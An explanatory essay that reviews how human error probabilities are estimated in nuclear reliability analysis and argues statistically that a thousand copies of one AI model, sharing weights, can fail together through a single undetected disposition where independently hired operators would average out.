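# Operator populations and replicated AI models as units of failure statistics

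## What a human error probability measures

Human reliability analysis is the branch of risk assessment that identifies the errors people may make in running a hazardous system and estimates how probable each error is. It grew out of work on nuclear weapons assembly and nuclear power. Its basic quantity is the human error probability, the number of times people make an error on a task divided by the number of opportunities to make it. Suppose a plant replaces a thousand human operators with a thousand running copies of one AI model, and the copies make errors on some task exactly as often as the people did. Whether the error rate still means the same thing depends on what it meant for people.

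Accidents at nuclear plants usually result from a combination of events, such as a pump failing to start, a relief valve sticking, and somebody misreading the gauge that would have revealed it. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers draw such sequences as a tree and assign a probability to every branch. For mechanical parts, they can usually work out the probability from engineering knowledge. For branches that depend on what an operator does, Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, describes how analysts obtain the probability. They break the job into small steps, identify the conditions that help or hinder each step (training, stress, the quality of the written procedure), and then quantify the chance of error. These branches account for much of the risk. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *P-203*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission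 (NRC), cite a 1994 handbook that lists human error among the root causes of 65 to 85 per cent of incidents in commercial nuclear power.

Their course includes a small worked example in which operators have to isolate the reactor's coolant system from the system that removes leftover heat. They may fail to respond to an alarm (probability 0.001), forget what the alarm requires (0.001), or leave both of two valves open (0.005). The last figure is the probability of missing the first valve, 0.01, times the probability of then missing the second, 0.5. The 0.5 is presumably so high because someone who has missed one valve is likely to miss the other. The three probabilities add up to 0.007, or seven failures in a thousand demands, and the analyst can enter that figure in the plant model next to the hardware failure rates.

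### Errors over opportunities

The best-known source of such figures is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Alan Swain introduced it at a symposium in 1962, and Boring describes it as still the most widely used method in the field. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set it out for nuclear plants in draft, and the final edition followed in 1983. Their measure is a plain fraction:

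$$\text{HEP} = \frac{\text{number of errors of a given type}}{\text{number of opportunities for that error}}$$

Swain and Guttmann define an error as any action that falls outside the limits the system can tolerate, and they attach no blame to the word. The operator may leave out a step, do it wrongly, out of order, too early or too late, or add something that nobody asked for. The error need not do any damage. Coffee spilled near the control board counts even if it lands on the floor, because it could have landed on the controls. If operators have 10,000 occasions to restore a valve and get it wrong on 100 of them, the human error probability is 0.01, regardless of which operators made the errors.

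THERP's tables list a nominal value for each type of action, meaning a generic error rate before any adjustment for local conditions. For routine, repetitive tasks, Boring and Gertman quote THERP values of 0.003 to 0.01 per operation. Each nominal value comes with a range. Swain and Guttmann give the example .01 (.002 to .02), which means that their best estimate is 0.01 and that they see only about a 10 per cent chance that the probability lies outside the range, split evenly between the two ends. Analysts can also express the range as an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. Boring and Gertman divide and multiply a nominal value of 0.001 by an error factor of 5 to get bounds of 0.0002 and 0.005. The analyst then scales the nominal value for stress, type of task and experience, and adjusts it again for dependence, the effect of one task's outcome on the next task.

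Swain and Guttmann explain that part of the range reflects variability in people and conditions, and the rest reflects their own uncertainty about the figures. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, the companion guide to the final handbook, Bell and Swain (1983) add that the bounds allow for differences in people's skill, experience and other personal characteristics. They also warn that the bounds rest on subjective judgement and are not statistical confidence limits.

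A reader who sees an error probability of .01 (.002 to .02) cannot tell whether careful operators err at .002 and careless ones at .02, or whether all operators err at about the same rate and the analysts are unsure what it is. Boring and Gertman use the modern terms, calling the first aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the phenomenon itself that more data cannot reduce, and the second epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data can reduce. An error factor represents both, so the interval includes individual differences, but nobody can separate them from the analysts' uncertainty.

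### Where the numbers come from

The formula suggests that someone has counted both errors and opportunities for error. Swain and Guttmann considered such counts the most useful data an analyst could have, but they had very little. Their listed sources include nuclear plants, training simulators, the process industries, military and industrial records, field studies, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. They call most of their values "derived data". Some are extrapolations from related measures of performance, though they admit that the relation is sometimes only marginal. Others are their best judgement as engineering psychologists, and they call this reliance on judgement "a regrettable state of affairs".

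Some of the data came from outside nuclear power. According to Boring, Swain and his colleagues at Sandia Laboratories collected human performance data through the 1960s mainly to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. Bell and Swain defend using data from other settings by arguing that a task elsewhere may involve the same cues, interpretations and responses as a task in a power plant. This argument is reasonable for reading a meter or turning a valve, but weaker for diagnosis in an emergency, and Bell and Swain concede that they had relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making.

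To address the shortage of human error data, the NRC was planning a data bank when Bell and Swain wrote, and was collecting error data from realistic simulator exercises for control room tasks. It also evaluated two ways of getting probabilities from experts, who either compared errors two at a time and picked the more likely one (paired comparisons) or gave a number for each probability (direct numerical estimation). Data were still scarce in August 2005, when the NRC hosted an expert workshop on better statistical methods for estimating these probabilities, partly because of concern that analysts made inadequate use of the human performance data they had.

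A nominal value of 0.003 is therefore usually a judgement about how often suitable operators would err if someone watched them do the task enough times, and seldom a record of three errors counted in a thousand attempts. Even if the judgement is poor, it is still about a frequency over many people and many trials.

### Slips and dispositions

"Humans never do anything exactly the same way twice," Swain and Guttmann remark, and most of that variation does no harm. They sort the errors that do result into three classes. Random errors come from ordinary scatter. If someone measures a length of pipe many times, for example, the readings spread around an average and a few fall outside the tolerance. Sporadic errors are rare departures from otherwise steady performance, such as a skilled marksman's occasional wild shot or a step that a technician skips after a telephone call. Systematic errors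 show a consistent bias. A technician may deliberately set trip points on the high side to avoid shutting the reactor down unnecessarily. A weld inspector worried about safety may reject sound welds close to the minimum standard, while one worried about production may pass welds slightly below it.

The first two classes are slips in the sense that matters for comparing people with machines. A slip varies from trial to trial: the same person does the same task correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, and no fact about that person on Monday would have settled what happened the next day. The two inspectors are different. Each has a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way when a certain condition holds, here the arrival of a borderline weld. It belongs to the inspector, and it will be there for the next borderline weld too. (Systematic error and disposition do not quite coincide.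 A miscalibrated gauge also produces a consistent bias, and there the fault is in the tool.)

The handbook's method mostly addresses causes of error outside the person. Swain and Guttmann distinguish errors caused by the work situation from errors caused by a characteristic of the worker, and they hold that the first kind greatly outnumbers the second in a well-run plant. If maintenance staff ignore a written procedure, they want the analyst to ask first whether it is badly written. They also consider the person who persistently refuses to follow a good procedure that everyone else follows, and say the plant can tell that person that compliance is a condition of the job. They write that others would soon notice a markedly error-prone operator, and that the plant would retrain, reassign or discharge him. Plants have therefore already removed many of the worst habits from the working population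 that the error probabilities describe, at least the habits that colleagues could see.

Human error probabilities leave out some dispositions entirely. Swain and Guttmann exclude malevolent behaviour by definition, since their subject is people who mean to do the right thing and sometimes fail. Bell and Swain likewise assume that everyone at the plant acts in what he or she believes to be the plant's best interest. Deliberate departures from the rules do count as errors when the motive is benign, as when an impatient operator vents slightly radioactive gas because the automatic system is slow. But such decisions are hard to quantify. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992), in *INTENT*, observed that risk assessments did not ordinarily include errors rooted in decisions, because analysts found them difficult to imagine in advance and had no method for estimating their probabilities from existing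 data. A human error probability is therefore most informative about errors such as forgetting a valve or misreading a dial, and much less informative about what an operator would choose to do in a situation that nobody has yet observed.

### The population behind the number

An AI model of the kind that might take over an operator's work consists largely of weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts and the developer stores in a file. A company can load the same file onto as many machines as it can pay for. Each running instance is a copy, and all copies have the same weights. A run is one attempt by one copy at one task. Two runs can still turn out differently, because a language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and draws each one at random from a probability distribution. The copies may also receive different contexts. A copy's context is everything it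 has in front of it in a run: instructions, tools, memory, and the situation it meets. Even so, copies are much more closely connected than two people who trained at the same plant, who have shared a syllabus and perhaps an instructor.

The failure propensity of a person or a copy of an AI model is the probability that this particular agent fails on a given task in a given context. A human error probability describes a population of operators doing a type of task, so it can differ greatly from the failure propensity of the person on shift. Boring and Gertman illustrate this by applying the THERP rate for routine repetitive operations, 0.003 to 0.01 errors per operation, to a concert pianist playing the first movement of Mozart's concerto K. 453. They count 3,996 critical keystrokes in the movement, which gives between 12 and 40 wrong notes per performance. That many would ruin a concert pianist's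 career, and the estimate is wrong because the rate describes other people doing different work.

According to Bell and Swain, unless the handbook's tables indicate otherwise, its figures apply to licensed and qualified staff with at least six months in their present jobs, working in a plant in normal operation, with no emergency to raise stress, tolerable light and noise, and administrative control about average for the industry. These conditions describe a population and its surroundings, and specify nothing about an individual member beyond a licence and six months' experience.

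A human error probability describes how often a population fails at a task, and it holds for a single operator only when that operator matches the average. For example, two hypothetical plants each have a thousand operators who share a task equally. In the first, every operator has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt. In the second, 990 operators never fail, and the other ten have a wrong belief about one valve and fail every time. Over enough attempts, the measured human error probability at both plants is 0.01. That figure is also each operator's own probability of failure in the first plant, but in the second, each operator's probability is either 0 or 1.

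## How a population of operators averages out individual differences

Suppose the second of those two plants had hired its thousand operators at random from a large workforce in which one person in a hundred has the wrong belief about the valve. The belief matters only when a certain situation, condition C, arises and an operator has to set the valve. Operators with the belief then always fail, and the others always succeed. If every operator meets condition C once, the expected number of failures is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. Both figures are the same for the first plant, where every operator has the same 1% chance of a slip, so the two plants can't be distinguished by counting failures.

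### One attempt each

The result holds for any mixture of people. Give operator $i$ a failure propensity $p_i$, drawn independently from a distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The distribution may put everyone close to $m$, or it may consist of a few people who always fail and many who never do. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the operator fails on a single attempt and 0 otherwise. Somebody who does not know operator $i$'s propensity has to average over all the possibilities:

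$$P(X_i = 1) = E[p_i] = m$$

The propensities are independent of one another, and so are the attempts. The plant therefore has $N$ independent events, each with probability $m$, and the number of failures $F$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(F = k) = \binom{N}{k} m^k (1-m)^{N-k}, \qquad E[F] = Nm, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(F) = Nm(1-m)$$

The spread $v$ does not appear in any of these expressions. It drops out because the variance of one operator's result has two parts:

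$$\mathrm{Var}(X_i) = \underbrace{m(1-m) - v}_{\text{luck on the day}} + \underbrace{v}_{\text{differences between people}} = m(1-m)$$

If people differ more, the outcome depends more on who is at the controls and less on luck, and the two changes cancel exactly.

With $N = 1000$ and $m = 0.01$, the mean number of failures is 10 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{9.9}$, or about 3.1. About 96 per cent of plants that hired this way would have between 4 and 16 failures. The chance of no failures is about 1 in 23,000. The chance that all thousand operators fail is $0.01^{1000}$, which is effectively zero.

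These figures describe the uncertainty of someone who does not yet know whom the plant has hired. Once the staff are hired, the number with the wrong belief is fixed. If it is 13, then every time all the operators meet condition C, exactly 13 of them will fail.

### Repeated attempts by the same people

Operators usually do a task more than once, and then the spread does matter. If each operator makes $k$ attempts and keeps the same propensity throughout, the expected number of failures is $Nkm$, and the variance is

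$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = Nk\,m(1-m)\,[1 + (k-1)\rho], \qquad \rho = \frac{v}{m(1-m)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which in this case is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same person. It is 0 when everyone has the same propensity to fail, and 1 when each person either always fails or always succeeds.

If each of the thousand operators makes ten attempts, the expected number of failures is 100 at both plants. The standard deviation is about 10 where everyone has a 1% chance of a slip. It is about 31 where one person in a hundred always fails, because ten attempts by the same operator give no more information than one. Between these extremes, if the operators' propensities average 1% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is a large spread, $\rho$ is only about 0.01 and the standard deviation of the total rises from 10 to 10.4. Differences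 of that size would double the variance only if each operator made about a hundred attempts.

Repeated attempts also show which operators have the disposition. An operator with a 1% chance of a slip on each attempt will almost never fail ten times in a row, so a plant that records failures by name would soon find the people with the wrong belief.

The distinction between people and attempts also matters when a plant adds a check. If the same operator tries twice, the probability of failing both times is $m^2 + v$. That is 1 in 10,000 where the errors are slips, but 1 in 100 where they come from a fixed belief, so in that case the second try doesn't reduce the risk. If a second, independently hired operator makes the other attempt, the probability that both fail is $m^2$, or 1 in 10,000, at either plant.

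### Accidents among munitions workers

The algebra allows for differences between people but does not show that they exist. An early test came from British factories during the First World War. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) asked whether workers who had several accidents were merely unlucky. If all workers run the same constant risk, the number of accidents per worker should follow a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for rare independent events, whose variance equals its mean.

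One of their data sets covers 648 women who worked on 6-inch high-explosive shells for five weeks. (The printed counts add up to 647.)

| Accidents per woman | Observed | Poisson, equal risk | Negative binomial, unequal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

More women had no accidents, and more had three or more, than the Poisson distribution predicts. To account for this, Greenwood and Yule assumed that each woman had her own accident rate $\lambda$, which they called her liability, and that these rates followed a skewed curve now known as the gamma distribution. Averaging the Poisson distribution over that curve produces the negative binomial distribution, which fits much better. They fitted the same formula to 14 sets of factory data and judged that the hypothesis came "reasonably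 well out of the test".

The size of the differences follows from a simple relation:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accidents}) = E[\lambda] + \mathrm{Var}(\lambda)$$

The observed counts have a mean of about 0.47 and a variance of about 0.69, so the women's liabilities have a variance of about 0.23 and a standard deviation of about 0.47, which is about as large as the mean. On the fitted curve, the 10% of women with the highest liability would account for about a third of all accidents.

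Yet these differences had little effect on the factory's total. The women had 301 accidents between them. The standard deviation of that total would have been about 17 if all the women had run the same risk, and it is about 21 with the estimated differences. A manager predicting the total for the next five weeks could have ignored the differences between the women almost entirely, even though some were several times as likely as others to have an accident.

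Such lasting differences are usually called accident proneness. *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, by Bates and Neyman, describes a Poisson rate that varies from person to person as the field's customary assumption since this early work. The accident counts do not prove that assumption. Greenwood and Yule also set out a rival explanation, in which everyone starts with equal risk and an accident changes the victim's later risk, and they thought both factors were probably at work. If the risk rises by a fixed amount with every accident, the rival explanation also produces a negative binomial distribution. The same distribution would arise if some of the women worked at more hazardous benches. Greenwood and Yule chose the gamma curve for convenience, as the data did not favour it over other skewed curves.

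### Differences between control-room crews

Nuclear plants put operators in crews, so the relevant differences are often between teams rather than individual people. The best evidence of these differences comes from simulators, which can put several crews through the same emergency. *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2021) reviews two large studies in which real crews responded to simulated accidents, one using the simulator of the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, and the other a simulator at a US plant. The crews worked through the procedures at different speeds, took different paths through them, and sometimes applied different procedures. The reasons included how crew members communicated, how urgent they felt the situation was, and how willing they were to act on their own knowledge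 of the plant.

The failure counts contain much less information than these descriptions. Greco and colleagues use Halden data on five situations, with three or four crews in each. In the two situations with extra time, no crew failed. In the hardest, with too little time, high stress, high complexity and poor procedures, all four crews failed. Results differed between crews only in the two situations in between, where one crew in four failed in the first and three in four failed in the second. With only one attempt per crew, these results can't show whether some crews were better than others or all had a middling chance of failing and some were lucky.

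Their own model represents the human error probability for a type of task as a distribution. The analyst first draws a probability $p_t$ for a particular version of the task, at a particular plant with its own displays and procedures. Each crew's probability $p_c$ then scatters around $p_t$. Both steps are lognormal, meaning that the logarithms follow a normal distribution:

$$\ln p_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma_t^2), \qquad \ln p_c \sim \mathcal{N}(\ln p_t, \sigma_c^2), \qquad \text{so} \quad \ln p_c \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma_t^2 + \sigma_c^2)$$

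The analyst starts with prior beliefs about the mean and the total spread and updates them with the counts of successes and failures. The usual alternative is to pool all crews and estimate a single probability. Greco and colleagues applied both methods to data from HuREX, a Korean programme that collects simulator records. One category, giving instructions to operate equipment, had 40 failures in 830 observations. Pooling gave a mean of 0.049, with 90 per cent of the probability between 0.036 and 0.064. The crew model gave almost the same mean, 0.048, but the corresponding range was 0.008 to 0.11.

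The means agree, as expected from the binomial result. The ranges differ because the narrow one shows how well the analyst knows the average over all crews and versions of the task, while the wide one shows where the probability for a particular crew on a particular version may lie. A plant that uses the narrow range for its own crews will be overconfident. In a further calculation with invented data, ten crews at one plant produced two failures, a rate of 0.2. An analyst who had pooled earlier results from elsewhere would still estimate that plant's error probability at about 0.06, but with the crew model the estimate rose to 0.09.

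The width of the crew model's range is less reliable than its mean. Greco and colleagues count only one attempt by each crew at each task, because repeat attempts by the same crew at the same task are hard to collect, and they call this the lowest possible amount of information on variability. But the binomial result implies that single attempts by independently drawn crews give no information about the spread, only about the mean, so the reported width must come largely from the lognormal form and the prior beliefs. The model also assumes that a crew that does badly on one task is no more likely than others to do badly on the next, so it cannot represent the lasting proneness that the munitions data suggest.

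### What operators have in common

The main objection to the averaging argument is that operators are not independent draws. They take the same courses, follow the same written procedures, read the same panels and pick up the same habits from colleagues. The crew model partly allows for this, since it treats crews as independent only after fixing $p_t$, the difficulty they all face.

A shared influence enters the mathematics in a different place from individual differences. Let $q$ be the average failure propensity that a training course produces, and suppose nobody knows $q$ in advance. For $N$ operators who all took the course,

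$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = N\,E[q(1-q)] + N^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The first term grows with the number of operators and the second with its square, so adding operators averages out their individual differences but not the effect of training they share. Suppose a plant is equally likely to have a good training course, after which operators fail 0.5 per cent of the time, and a poor one, after which they fail 1.5 per cent of the time. A thousand operators should still produce 10 failures on average, but the standard deviation is 5.9, compared with 3.1 if they failed independently. For 100,000 operators, the expected number is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 500, compared with about 31 for independent operators.

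Two accidents illustrate such a common cause. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at about 9 per cent of full power when it lost the feedwater to its steam generators. A relief valve opened to release the rising pressure and stuck open. Over about 21 minutes, the pressure in the reactor's coolant system fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch. Coolant was escaping, but the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure, was high. Operators took the high level to mean the system had recovered and shut off the high-pressure injection that was replacing the lost water. An engineer who reviewed the data afterwards warned in a memorandum that shutting off the injection would have been acceptable only once the coolant was safely below its boiling point. In fact, the system contained a mixture of water and steam.

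Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had nearly the same sequence: lost feedwater, a stuck relief valve, and a high level in the pressurizer. The panel light showed only that the power used to open the valve was off, and the operators assumed the valve had closed. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. They too cut back the emergency injection. The plant lost some 32,000 gallons of coolant in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the system's capacity, and part of the core melted.

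Boring and Gertman trace the decision to cut back injection at Three Mile Island to an excessive emphasis on keeping the pressurizer from going "solid", that is, filling completely with water and losing its cushion of steam. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, also points to training in the title of his account of the later accident, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The crews at the two plants had no members in common, but they applied the same rule to the same misleading reading.

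Two crews are too few to give a rate, and the cases are famous because both crews made the mistake, so they do not show how many other crews would have left the pumps running. Still, if operators learned a rule in training, most people who took that training should have learned it. If instead one crew in a hundred had come to the rule independently, the chance that two given crews both had it would be 1 in 10,000.

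Training also contributed to a later accident at the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in 2010, when operators re-energised a faulty electrical circuit and caused a second fire. According to Boring and Gertman, earlier simulator sessions had conditioned the crew to expect the wrong response from the plant.

Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, an earlier version of the NRC course, summarise the reports of 40 special inspection teams that investigated plant events. Management and organisation figured in 83 per cent of the reports, procedures in 65 per cent, system design in 58 per cent, training in 40 per cent and individual issues in 38 per cent. The categories overlap, and an investigator may find a bad procedure easier to document than a bad habit. But the most frequent causes on the list are shared ones, which would affect anybody who worked at that plant.

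People share some tendencies even when they work for different employers. Kelly and Boring give their students a test of population stereotypes, the expectations that most people have about how an object works, such as which way to turn a knob to raise the number on a display. A panel that violates such an expectation is likely to lead nearly everyone who uses it to make the same error, just as programmers who work separately can make the same mistakes.

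### How THERP handles dependence

Human reliability analysts have long known about this problem. Kelly and Boring date the first technique that allowed for dependence between operators, or between tasks, to 1967. Swain and Guttmann treat dependence as a continuum and represent it by five points. The analyst starts with the probability $N$ that a person would fail if nothing had gone wrong before. ($N$ is their symbol and no longer means the number of operators.) The analyst then judges how closely the task depends on the previous one, which someone else may have performed, and uses the formula for that level of dependence to calculate the probability of failure given that the previous task failed.

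| Level of dependence | Probability of failure after a failure | With $N$ = 0.01 | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | $(1+19N)/20$ | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | $(1+6N)/7$ | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | $(1+N)/2$ | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Under complete dependence, a second operator who checks the first one's work adds nothing. Even under low dependence, the pair is six times as likely to fail together as two independent people. In Boring and Gertman's training example, the 0.5 probability of missing a second valve is close to the value for high dependence.

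All five formulas have the same form:

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = c + (1-c)N, \qquad c = 0,\ \tfrac{1}{20},\ \tfrac{1}{7},\ \tfrac{1}{2},\ 1$$

The second person repeats the first one's failure with probability $c$ and otherwise acts independently. If both people have the same overall probability of failure, $c$ is also the correlation between their results. The five levels are therefore correlations of 0, 0.05, 0.14, 0.5 and 1.

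Swain and Guttmann intended the formulas for short sequences, such as two operators who watch the same panel or a checker who follows a maintenance worker. In a large population, even weak dependence greatly increases the variation in the number of failures. If every pair among the thousand operators had a correlation of 0.05, THERP's level for low dependence, the expected number of failures would still be 10, but the standard deviation would be about 22 instead of 3.1. The thousand would be equivalent to a sample of only about 20 independent operators. Even a correlation of 0.001 between every pair would double the variance compared with independent operators.

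### Independence as fact and as assumption

Operators who share the same training can still act differently. In the HuREX data, operators performing the same category of task succeeded 790 times and failed 40 times, and at Halden, crews in the same simulated emergency chose different procedures. If one operator picked up a belief from a misread manual or a habit from a previous job, there is no reason to expect the next person the plant hires to share it. Errors with personal causes like these can reasonably be treated as independent, so they average out across the population.

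It is harder to establish whether anything else connects the operators. The munitions data show only how women within a factory differed from one another. A hazard that affected all of them would have raised the average, but the pattern of counts would not have revealed it. Analysts therefore rely on assumptions. The crew model treats crews as independent once the task conditions are fixed, and in THERP the analyst chooses the level of dependence. Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021) note in *Crew performance variability in human error probability quantification* that current methods still rely mainly on expert judgement even for the differences between crews.

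The correlations that matter for a thousand operators are also too small to detect in the available experiments. Testing four crews in one simulated emergency could show that nearly all crews share a fault, as the hardest Halden situation perhaps did, but it could not distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero.

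## Why copies of one model remove the averaging

The plant could instead replace the thousand operators with a thousand copies of one AI model. In this example, training has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a model that always sets the valve wrongly in condition C, and otherwise produces one that always sets it correctly. The copies have the same weights, so either all of them have the fault or none does. If each copy meets condition C once, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of 1,000 failures. The expected number is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 99.5, compared with 3.1 for people hired separately. The copies cannot produce exactly ten failures, which is the most likely result with the human staff.

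### The argument and its premises

The argument behind this example has no standard statement. Its parts come from human reliability analysis, reliability engineering and writing on AI risk, and put together they look like this:

1. An error rate is a mean over the agents who do a task, and it does not show how failures are spread among them.
2. People acquire their dispositions largely separately, so each new operator is a new draw.
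3. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a single draw settles the disposition of all of them.
4. An agent with a harmful disposition fails when the condition that activates it arises.

If all four conditions hold, copies may have the same expected error rate as people, but the spread around that rate no longer shrinks as the number of copies grows.

The size of the effect depends on how closely the outcomes of two copies go together. Let $X_i$ be 1 if copy $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Each copy fails with probability $m$, so each $X_i$ has variance $m(1-m)$. Let $r$ be the intraclass correlation, here the correlation between the outcomes of two copies, which makes the covariance of any pair $r\,m(1-m)$. The variance of the total number of failures $F$ is the sum of $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances:

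$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = N\,m(1-m) + N(N-1)\,r\,m(1-m)$$

Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the fraction of copies that fail:

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{F}{N}\right) = \frac{m(1-m)\,[1+(N-1)r]}{N}$$

If $r$ is 0, this is the ordinary binomial result, and the variance falls towards zero as $N$ grows. If $r$ is 1, the $N$ cancels and the variance stays at $m(1-m)$ however many copies there are. For anything in between, the variance falls only as far as $r\,m(1-m)$. With $m = 0.01$, the expected fraction is 1% in every case below, and the standard deviation in percentage points is:

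| Correlation $r$ | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 0.31 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 9.95 | 9.95 | 9.95 |

The value of $r$ comes from uncertainty about the model. Suppose that the model's failure propensity $p$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$ in the eyes of somebody who does not yet know how training turned out, and that once $p$ is fixed, each copy's attempt is a separate matter of luck. Two copies then both fail with probability $E[p^2] = m^2 + v$, so their covariance is $v$ and

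$$r = \frac{v}{m(1-m)}$$

This is the same expression as the correlation between two attempts by one person. In this calculation, a thousand copies making one attempt each are therefore equivalent to one person making a thousand attempts, so a plant that runs a thousand copies has sampled only one operator.

### How well the premises hold

Human operators' errors are only partly independent. Operators who took the same course may all have learned the same wrong rule, as the crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island apparently had, and in a large population even weak dependence widens the spread considerably. The same formula applies to people and copies, but the size of $r$ differs. When errors come from a rule taught to everyone, people may be almost as dependent as copies. People will be close to independent when errors come from habits that individuals picked up in previous jobs, which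 copies can't do because they have no separate work histories.

One draw settles the outcome for all copies exactly as long as every machine runs the same file in the same context. A plant could avoid depending on a single draw by using several models. With ten independently trained models and a hundred copies of each, the chance of no failures would be about 90% and the standard deviation of the number of failures about 31. Averaging would return in proportion to the number of models, and adding more copies of each would not help. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that organisations mostly don't do this because making agents different takes resources and gives up the advantages of standardisation. They also warn that models from different developers may have similar architectures and training methods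 and overlapping training data, so ten models may amount to fewer than ten independent draws.

It is also unclear what population a 1 in 100 chance of a faulty model refers to. If one operator in a hundred has the wrong belief about the valve, a survey of the workforce could in principle count them. For a model, the equivalent figure is the share of training runs that produce a faulty model, but a developer who trains one large model has no set of runs to count. The 1 in 100 is then mostly a judgement about a single model that either has the disposition or does not. In risk assessment this uncertainty is called epistemic, and examining the model under the right condition can remove it, whereas hiring another thousand operators would still bring in some who hold the wrong belief.

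The mean is unchanged only for an analyst who sets a probability before anyone knows how the model behaves in condition C. A plant that puts its copies into condition C will observe a failure rate of either 0% or 100%, never the 1% it expected.

The bad disposition need not always cause failure either. Suppose it causes failure in only half of the runs in which condition C arises, and the chance of getting a model with it is 2%, which keeps the expected number of failures at 10. Then there is a 98% chance of no failures and a 2% chance of about 500. The correlation is about 0.5 and the standard deviation is 70, so halving the disposition's failure rate has reduced the standard deviation by less than a third.

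A very weak disposition has no noticeable effect on the spread for a thousand copies, but a large one for a million. If every copy has a 1% chance of a slip, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that a disposition raises this to 2%, then $r$ is only about 0.0001. The standard deviation of the number of slips rises from about 3.2 to 3.3 for a thousand copies, and from about 100 to 1,000 for a million, because $r$ is multiplied by the number of copies. Shared weights produce a large spread only when they may contain a disposition that nobody has yet ruled out. If the developer already knows that the model slips 1% of the time in condition C and that the slips are pure chance, $r$ is 0, and a thousand copies are statistically the same as a thousand people who each have a 1% chance of a slip.

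### Three meanings of "perfectly correlated"

Writers sometimes describe copies of a model as perfectly correlated, which can mean that the copies have the same propensity to fail, that they have the same outcome when they receive the same input, or that they fail at the same moment. Shared weights guarantee only the same propensity, and only for copies in the same context.

Two copies with the same propensity can easily have different outcomes. If both fail half the time in condition C, and chance decides each run separately, they agree in only half of paired runs. If both fail 1% of the time, they agree in about 98% of paired runs, but almost entirely because both succeed, and their failures may be unrelated. Their outcomes are guaranteed to match on the same input only if the propensity is 0 or 1, or if something removes chance from the runs.

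Copies that have identical outcomes on identical inputs can still fail years apart, because condition C may reach one of them today and another much later. They all fail at once only if the condition arises for all of them at once. This would happen if a thousand copies received the same faulty instruction at noon, but it might not if they were at separate plants with separate valve problems.

The difference in timing matters to engineers, who call the failure of several units for one shared reason a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, collects several competing definitions. The nuclear industry's definition requires the faulty states to exist simultaneously or within a short time, and Smith and Watson's 1980 definition requires the failures to fall within a critical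 period, such as the duration of a flight. By these definitions, a disposition that all copies share meets most of the conditions for a common-cause failure, but the copies must also fail close together in time.

Rausand and Lundteigen divide the shared cause into a root cause, which would prevent the failure if corrected, and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several units to the root cause. The coupling factors they list include having the same software, procedures or staff. For the copies, the root cause is the disposition and the coupling factor is the set of weights. For the nuclear crews, the root cause was a rule about the pressurizer, and the coupling factor was presumably the training. Smith and Watson's definition also excludes cascades, in which one unit's failure causes the next unit to fail, and a thousand copies can fail together without exchanging any messages.

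### When the spread makes things worse

Suppose each failure at the plant costs the same amount to repair, and the costs add up. The expected cost is then ten repairs with either workforce, although the copies are riskier in the way that one large bet is riskier than a thousand small ones. An owner who can afford a thousand repairs, and cares only about the average over many such decisions, has no reason to prefer people to copies.

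Expected harm rises if failures do more damage when they happen together. Suppose the plant's emergency staff can fix 20 failures, and every failure beyond those does lasting damage. With people hired independently, the chance of more than 20 failures is less than 1 in 600, and the expected number of unhandled failures is below 0.003. With the copies, there is a 1% chance that 980 failures go unhandled, so the expected number is 9.8. The expected lasting damage is more than 3,000 times as large, even though the error rate is the same.

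Other systems work only if all thousand agents set their valves correctly. The independent staff has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of doing this, while the copies do it 99% of the time. When one failure does all the harm, it is better for failures to happen together. The argument against copies therefore depends on a premise about harm as well as one about shared weights. Either the harm must grow faster than the number of failures, or the system must rely on some agents to make up for the mistakes of others.

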